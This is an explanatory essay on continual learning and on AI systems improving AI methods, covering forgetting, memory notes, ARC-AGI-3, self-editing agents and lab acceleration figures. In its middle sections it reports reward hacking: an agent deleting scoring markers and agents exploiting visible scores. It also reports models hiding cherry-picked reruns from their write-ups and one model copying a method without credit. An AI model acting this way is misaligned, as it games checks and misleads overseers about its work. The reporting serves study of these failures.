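A model that ranks drug candidates learns nothing on its own from the trial results that arrive years later, because its developers froze its weights before releasing it. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that AI models in use learn "essentially nothing", and that engineers do the learning for them by gathering new data and building another model. A model can pick up a rule from its prompt, but it loses the rule once the prompt is gone. To retain what it learns, a system needs either weights that change with experience or storage outside the weights.

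The obvious approach is to keep running gradient descent while people use the model, but the network can then forget what it knew and, separately, lose its ability to learn.

### Forgetting

Researchers call the first problem catastrophic forgetting: training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. Two weights are enough to show how it happens. Take a network whose output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

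with both weights starting at 0. The first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally and stops at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, only $w_1$ changes, and it rises to 3. The network now does the new task perfectly but answers 4 on the old one.

Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on the two examples together would find them. Training on the second example alone can't, because the loss no longer includes the first example. Real networks have far more weights, but many tasks share them, and training on one task does nothing to protect the others.

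Developers therefore keep the old data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that they usually add a lot of new data by discarding the network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare's group, which includes Sutton, studied the second problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. They used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and paired up its 1,000 categories to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. The network kept all its weights for the next task except those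 into its final layer. The tasks didn't get harder, so a lasting fall in the scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did no better than a network with no hidden layers. The many network designs and training settings the researchers tried affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

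In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but after 40 categories it did worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old categories.

The third experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned rewards for moving forwards. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed how slippery the floor was. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that developers also use on language models, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the floor stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. A reinforcement learner's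 data changes whenever its behaviour does, so its task keeps changing even when its environment doesn't.

Many neurons in these networks had gone dormant, and the others had become more alike. In a common type of network, a neuron that always outputs zero also has a slope of zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Long training removes the variety that a network gets from its random starting weights.

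The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting variety back. (Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent.) It keeps a running score of how much each neuron contributes:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's output and $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. From time to time the method resets the neuron with the lowest score. It gives the neuron new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the network's answers barely change. A new neuron starts with a score of zero and would be first in line for another reset, so the method leaves it alone for a while. Resets are rare. In the 100-category experiment, a layer of 512 neurons had about one every 200 updates. With this change, and a little weight decay for the ant, the networks kept learning in all three experiments.

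Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their experiments are better evidence for the loss of learning ability than for that conclusion. Weight decay, which involves no randomness, was enough on its own to keep the network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and it largely kept the simulated ant walking as the floor changed. Continual backpropagation did even better on the ImageNet tasks.

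It is also unclear how much the problem affects large language models, since testing them this way would have cost far too much. In another experiment, which used scrambled images of handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, though even those with 10,000 neurons per layer lost some. The researchers noted that a network may lose none over a few tasks. A developer might therefore see the problem when updating a model after every conversation, but may never see it over ten updates.

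Continual backpropagation lets a network go on learning, but these experiments don't show that the network would remember what it learned earlier. The ImageNet experiment never went back to the old pairs of categories, and the 100-category experiment kept showing the network its old material.

### Prompts and written notes

Most systems in use avoid both problems by keeping their weights fixed. Chen and colleagues group the improvements a system can make during use by how long they last. A better draft of an answer lasts until the task ends, a weight update made for the current task lasts for a session, and changes to the files and software around the model can accumulate indefinitely.

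A long prompt is the simplest substitute for lasting learning. It can hold a full record of what the model has seen and done in a session, and adding to it can't damage what the model already knows. But prompts have a size limit, and when one is full, the software must either drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Even if a prompt never filled up, the model would have to process it again each time, and it wouldn't carry over to other sessions.

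Written notes can outlast the session. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, describe a system from Alibaba that builds up its own store of notes while the model's weights stay fixed. The store has three parts:

- instructions that the model always sees
- skills, which are packages of know-how that it loads when they seem relevant
- memories of how earlier attempts went, which it uses when revising the other two

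Recursa starts by reading the documents of a new field, writing summaries with links to the sources, and setting itself practice tasks. It then works through training tasks in a loop. Copies of the model attempt the tasks, and another copy uses the feedback to work out what went wrong, for example that the system found the right contract but relied on the wrong clause. Recursa then edits the notes and retries the affected tasks, along with some it had already passed. It keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones, which guards against forgetting.

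Zhu and colleagues tested the system on legal work that depends on what a particular firm knows. On tasks it hadn't practised, the share of its answers that passed every check rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The system had no help from a stronger model, but people supplied the training tasks and a way to give feedback on them. In a field without such feedback, the model would have to judge its own work.

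Byrnes complained in 2025 that a chatbot which spotted a bad idea lost the insight when the conversation ended. A store like Recursa's partly answers that complaint, because the model can use a lesson from one task in the next. People can also read the notes, check them against the sources and delete mistakes, none of which is easy with weights. The main weakness is that the model itself never changes. The notes can tell it what to look for, but a model that often misreads contracts will have the same problem with its notes about contracts.

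### Changing the weights during use

In test-time training, a system updates its weights while it is in use, to fit the problem it is solving. On an ARC-AGI puzzle, for example, a network can train on the solved examples before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method as the breakthrough of the 2024 ARC-AGI contest. It reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the team that won the 2025 contest also used it. Forgetting matters little here, because the next puzzle has a different rule and the system can discard the update.

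SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, aims to make lasting updates to a model. The model reads something new and writes its own training data about it, for example by spelling out what a passage implies. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the model on that data. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write better data by rewarding it when the update improves its answers. The model does part of the work that engineers usually do, but this kind of update causes forgetting, and Zweiger and colleagues found that the model forgot earlier material as the updates accumulated.

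Newer work skips the training data and edits the weights directly. Takehi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read and edit the weights of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Changing 0.016% of them raised the model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the small model could edit its own weights. The model reads some of its weights and proposes an edit, such as multiplying a block of numbers by a constant. A fixed program applies the edit to a copy and tests the copy on practice questions. If the copy gets more of them right than the original, it replaces the original and proposes the next edit.

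The best runs, selected from many, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%, and on the competition problems from 7.0% to 32.2%. Runs that the researchers had chosen in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on the competition problems.

The model showed little understanding of its edits. Its stated reason for one successful edit was to undo a mistaken multiplication of some weights by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied them by that number again. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid. The researchers also replaced the model with a program that proposed edits at random. In a like-for-like comparison on GSM8K, random edits did as well as the model's. On the competition problems, they needed about 70% more attempts to find any improvement and still did worse.

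Some of the best edits changed only 16 numbers, which controlled how quickly one layer discards recent input. Sixteen numbers can't hold much knowledge of mathematics, so the edits must mostly have brought out abilities the model had already gained in training. This is useful, but it differs from learning from experience. The scores also don't show whether the edits harmed the model's other abilities.

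### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's team released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn by playing. Each of its 135 games uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer for choosing a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. It must find out what the keys do, infer the goal and use what it learns on one level to finish harder ones.

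The score measures how quickly a player learns. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model gets

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore describes the games as fully solvable by people, but this doesn't mean that most people would solve them all.

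At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled its developers because the model had finished much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some short notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

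OpenAI switched to a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Chollet found such settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

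Since September, ARC Prize has run two kinds of test. In the standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, which uses the developer's own software, the model also keeps its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores on a set of private games were 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% in the other. When it kept its reasoning, the model took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

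ARC Prize's *Results*, updated to 20 November, lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These appear to be scores with the reasoning kept, because the standard scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the organisation's December results are much lower:

| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
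| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so better memory alone added between 16 and 48 points. Memory does not explain everything, though. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the harder private games with only its own notes than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the easier public games with its reasoning kept. The newer model was better at working out the rules from what it had seen. It wrote terse, exact notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and invented a shorthand for each game.

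Some of that improvement may have come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the earlier puzzles. When Gemini 3 solved one, its reasoning used the contest's code for turning numbers into colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Developers could likewise train a model on thousands of invented games, and then part of what looks like learning by playing would have happened before the model's release. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones to limit this.

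These scores are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar system through its own actions, at least when the system is small and follows strict rules. They are not evidence of lasting change, because the notes and reasoning cover only one game. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the test doesn't require players to improve from one game to the next.

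### Whether the weights have to change

Dupoux and colleagues think that a system must be able to change itself permanently. They argue that a bigger training set can't replace this ability, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases that were missing from the training data. Further training on data from the new setting helps, but people have to run it, and the original network wasn't built to adapt. They think the machine should do its own learning, as an animal does.

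The case for memory plus regular retraining is that it already works for many tasks. The system keeps notes on what it learns from day to day, and periodic retraining builds the general lessons into a new model. New models now come out often. ARC Prize's table has entries for GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within little more than four months. If a retrained model appears every month or two and good notes cover the gap, continuously updating the weights may add little, and it would risk making the model forget what it had already learned.

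Which side is right depends partly on how much of its learning a system can write down. The simulated ant's gait is a pattern of forces at eight joints, and a paragraph of advice would not reproduce it. But notes can include programs. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra used a programming tool to write a program for finding its way, then others for fighting and for predicting the patrols. It checked its predictions against what it saw. Programs could store many skills that nobody could put into sentences.

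The size of the store of notes matters too. An experienced lawyer doesn't reread her old cases before each new one, but a model with fixed weights has to find the right note every time, and it can't use a lesson it fails to look up. According to Faisal, the method that won first prize for papers in the 2026 ARC contest keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. This kind of search helps most when the model knows what it is looking for, and less with the kind of experience that changes what a person notices.

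Retraining also has a limit, because a new general model learns only from what its developers put into the training data. That won't include what one copy learned about a law firm's contracts unless somebody collects it, which the firm might not allow. The firm could instead train its own copy on the notes. Zhu and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which the model trains on the notes it has written. That would combine the two positions, since the weights would change permanently, but in batches and from text that people could check first. It would also bring back the risk of forgetting, unless each batch included enough of the old material. Recursa does not yet train on its notes, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

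## Can AI systems invent better learning methods?

Recursa would need a safe way to train on its own notes, and nobody has yet found a reliable one. According to the bypass argument, people don't need to find one, because AI systems will soon be good enough at research to look for it themselves. AI systems have already improved some AI learning methods. How much this supports the argument depends on what people decided beforehand, such as the score to beat, the starting point and the kinds of change allowed.

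### Search with a fixed score

In 2020 Esteban Real, Chen Liang and their colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero to evolve learning methods from empty programs. Each method was a short program with three parts, which prepared the memory, made a prediction and learned from each example. The programs could use only basic mathematics, such as adding two lists of numbers, and had no built-in networks or gradient descent.

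The system kept a population of programs. It repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the most accurate one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. It measured accuracy on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of heavily shrunken photographs apart. Each test had to use little compute because good programs are rare, perhaps one in a trillion even for an easy task.

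The search rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. It then added refinements, including multiplying inputs together and averaging the weights during training. The best program got 84% of new images right, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. Most of what it found resembled existing techniques, but the researchers had not put those into the search. They had chosen the mathematical operations, the three-part form and the tasks.

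A later search produced a reinforcement learning rule that beat the ones people had designed. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. In temporal difference learning, people decide that the agent should predict its future reward. Here the agent, a network playing video games, also produced lists of numbers with no set meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, supplied the targets for them. Let $\theta$ be the agent's weights and $\phi$ the meta-network's. One round of training is then roughly

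$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta D(t_\phi, o_\theta), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi J(\theta'),$$

where $o_\theta$ is the agent's output, $t_\phi$ is the target, $D$ measures the gap between them, $J$ is the reward that the updated agent earns, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The formula on the left moves the agent towards its targets. The one on the right works out how slightly different targets would have changed the agent's later reward, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

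The researchers ran the search on 57 Atari games. They then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents, which outscored agents trained by the best human-designed methods, including MuZero. It also beat those methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search, so its advantage was not limited to Atari. The search took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary experiments.

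People supplied the games, the rewards, the agent's design and the general form of the learning rule, but not the rule itself. Because the rule is a network instead of a formula, they had to study it afterwards to find out what its predictions meant. The rule is a good example of what Clune hoped to get by searching for learning algorithms.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses a language model instead of random changes to improve programs. People write a starting program and another program that scores it. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and propose edits, and the system runs each result and keeps the good ones. One task was to find a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's own training. The solution made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that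 the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

Claude helped to train a tiny adder, but Gemini helped to train Gemini, so this gain went back to the kind of system that produced it. Gemini still learned by the same method, though, only slightly faster, and a 1% saving does little to help find the next improvement.

Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives newer agents a similar problem. They have to compress a fixed file as far as possible, and the size of the program that unpacks it counts toward the total. This rewards good prediction, because predictable data takes fewer bits to store. Each agent gets one graphics chip (GPU), 24 hours of experiments and no internet access. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, reaching 1.2505 bits per byte at a cost of $443. That is about 0.6% larger than the 1.2435 achieved by the reference, a human-built neural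 network compressor called NNCP. The agents may well have read about NNCP in training, so this mostly tests how well they can engineer a known kind of system.

### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent's harness, the software around its language model, is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), Jenny Zhang, Clune and their colleagues had an agent edit its own harness over 80 rounds. The system tested each new version on programming tasks, kept every working version in an archive, and could build the next version from any of them. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine design would have required a proof that each change was useful.

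The best agent's share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14% to 31% on a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The agent's changes to itself included a finer way of viewing files and a step that writes several solutions and picks the best. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and people supplied the model, the tasks and the rule for choosing parent agents.

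Like EURISKO, the system also gamed its evaluation. In a separate experiment, the researchers scored versions of the system on how rarely they made up results for tools they had not run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program relied on.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, took more care to keep the score out of reach. Their system, AIDE², came from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives some code, a score and a fixed budget in dollars, and edits the code to raise the score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent. Each new version $a$ gets a grade,

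$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that the agent hands in for task $t$, and $r_t$ is that solution's score on data the agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Because every version has the same budget, an agent can't win simply by spending more.

One run lasted eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites. Seven of them together raised the record from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted changes included a new way of choosing which solution to work on next and methods for compressing the agent's growing memory. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

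The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

- difficult optimisation puzzles from programming contests
- machine learning competitions
- realistic research code
- the core of a weather-forecasting model

The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four tasks. Its result on the weather task is the most impressive, because the selection tasks included nothing similar. Both of the evolved agents that the researchers tested found the same family of changes to the model's calculations in each of three attempts. The starting agent and the human-built one each found something comparable at most once.

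The gains were uneven, though. A version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on the machine learning competitions and the weather task. On another set of tasks, the share of attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the visible score fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. The human-built agent's share was 39%.

People supplied the tasks, grading, budgets, selection rule and starting agent. A human-built agent also did the rewriting throughout, and it ran on a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.7) than the agents it edited (Gemini 3 Flash). Each improved agent became the next one to be edited but never did the editing, so the run left out the essential step in recursive self-improvement.

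Srikanth and colleagues tried one of the improved agents as the editor, and it kept finding improvements. But the results were so noisy, and further runs so expensive, that they couldn't tell whether it was a better editor than the human-built agent.

### What these runs show about recursion

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found this gap throughout the field. They compared the claims and tests in 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. A study might claim that its final system is better than the one it started with, that the process is reliable, or that the improver, the part that proposes changes, has improved. These claims need different evidence.

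A good final score supports the claim about the system, but not the claim about the improver. To test the improver, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver in this way.

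Many studies compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. Zhang, Clune and colleagues did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the version with a fixed improver did worse. This comparison is useful, but it can't isolate the improver's contribution, because the two runs soon differ in the systems being improved as well as in their improvers.

Reliability also got little attention. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, and 60% tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it. In a smaller random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were 14% and 45%. These low figures don't mean the claims are false, since a proper test is expensive and most studies didn't run one.

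Testing on fresh tasks matters because picking the best of many attempts inflates the score. If 99 rewrites of an agent changed nothing useful, but chance gave their grades a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would still probably look about 0.05 better than the original. AIDE²'s rise of 0.075 came from 99 rewrites, so its results on the four outside benchmarks are better evidence of progress than the rise.

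### Rediscovering a method

All these searches began with something that people had already built or defined. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI designed to test whether a model could invent a new learning method itself. The agent had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch compared its result with the gain from a recently published method that the model had never seen.

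The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning often trains a model only on whether an attempt succeeded, while SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message. Given the feedback on its failed attempt, the model changes the probability it assigns to each next word. Training then pushes the model to give similar answers without the feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, but had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next on their own. Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for this and excluded the gains that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol knew. Epoch's longer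 report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which inflates a score just as picking the best of 99 useless rewrites would. Their records show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A person would have to check every result from such a researcher, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

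Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and some scored higher. But their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't credit, and it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". The test therefore can't show whether its higher score came from better research or a better memory of the literature. The same problem will affect any test based on a published paper, because the strongest models tend to have the most recent training data.

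Even though they knew the method, none of the newer models fully matched the original paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So these models struggled both to think of a new idea and to make a known one work.

InnovationEval has so far compared the models with only one human method, SDPO, which was a success. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and the failures rarely become well-known papers. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might not have matched it either. The test is good evidence that these models could not produce such a method on demand, but weaker evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

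### Questions without a score

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve, but much research has no such number, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research, using what they call shadow evaluations. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then worked on the same questions for six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised them or found them online.

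The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both runs stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use it.

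The agents also reviewed their own work and found many of the problems that the experts later found. They responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. So the trouble was at least partly in acting on their judgements. Byrnes's account of discernment requires a system to judge ideas and also to act on those judgements, by dropping the ideas it rejects and building on the ones it keeps. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

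Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The lead researchers are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. They acknowledged this and recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. A reader pointed out that the experiment tested a particular harness along with the models. The harness partly determines when an agent stops exploring, how it uses its budget and when it calls for a review, and AIDE² improved its agents by changing this kind of code.

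### Inside the laboratories

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

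The company updated its figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table also draws on *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures.

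| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents. The agents are still clearly valuable. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

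Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work measured had reached AL5, at which the system would also find the problem and decide what to do about it. The figures depend on how Anthropic interpreted internal records such as Slack messages.

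These figures describe who does the work, not how fast the models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating the speed of improvement. It estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a broad index of test scores, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Readers can't check much of this evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

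*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists other weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI systems have long made their fastest progress.

The economist's question is what else Anthropic increased. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

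$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but experiments are a separate cost. If AI doubles $L$ and the company doubles $C$ to keep up, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of that. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. One could reply that AI deserves some credit for the extra experiments too, since they were worth paying for only because there were more ideas to test.

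The same formula can be used to check employees' estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that held for the whole company and computing power stayed the same, software progress would be $12^{0.55}$ times as fast as before, or about 3.9 times. That is about twice the speed-up METR measured, so either the estimates are too high or they hold for only part of the work.

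Other laboratories report much less acceleration. The Russian report puts progress on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate, which starts from late 2024. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

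A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two statements could both be true, because the work may have changed within weeks, or AI may help the company release models more often without making each year's progress larger. But the measurements that accompanied the October statement deserve more weight than a remark in an interview until newer measurements appear.

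The companies' figures are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and kinds of work, and each company has its own reasons to look fast or careful. None of the companies has published a swap test, in which an earlier and a later model get the same research problem and computing budget.

### Where tuning ends and invention begins

Tuning means adjusting an existing method, for example by changing how long training lasts. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an informal test, shows how much apparent research can be tuning. The task was to train an image classifier as fast as possible. In the reported results, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an earlier record mainly by cutting the number of passes through the data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. Every run of both models ended in that range. Claude Fable improved on a stronger solution that the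 other two had failed to improve, partly by changing how the network summarises an image and how the software uses the chip.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar shift in their own work. Infobae reports that they attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people.

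The reinforcement learning rule from 2025 was new, and it beat the human designs. The success of AI systems now depends less on whether they are adjusting old methods or finding new ones than on how soon a candidate can be scored, and by what. Where a program can score each attempt within minutes or hours, AI systems can find new mechanisms as well as tune old ones. Where scoring takes longer, or someone first has to decide what to measure, agents have mostly recombined known methods or abandoned good directions too soon, although they are starting to contribute ideas when they work with people.

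Mathematics fits this pattern, since a proof checker can quickly check whether a proof is correct, and Claude found the central 3-SAT algorithm without human input. Learning methods are harder to evaluate because a method that helps a small network, where researchers can test it quickly, may not help a large one, and finding out takes an expensive training run. AIDE² avoided this expense by improving the harness and leaving the models' weights unchanged.

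By this standard, the missing method for continual learning is a fairly good target for automated search. A researcher could train a small network on a series of tasks and score each candidate rule by how well the network learns the newest task and remembers the oldest. Dohare and colleagues' image tasks already provide half of that test. Discernment is a much worse target, because scoring judgement about unsolved problems would require already knowing which ideas will turn out to matter. One of the OpenAI researchers thought people still had a better sense of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

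## How researchers' opinions changed as networks grew

That researcher's doubt is reasonable, because confident statements about neural networks, both optimistic and pessimistic, have turned out wrong. In the late 1950s *The New York Times* described Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network, as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. *Transformer* recounts that by 1971, when Rosenblatt died, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. As networks grew, many researchers publicly changed their minds, often giving their reasons in statements that can be dated.

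### Yudkowsky in 1998 and 2008

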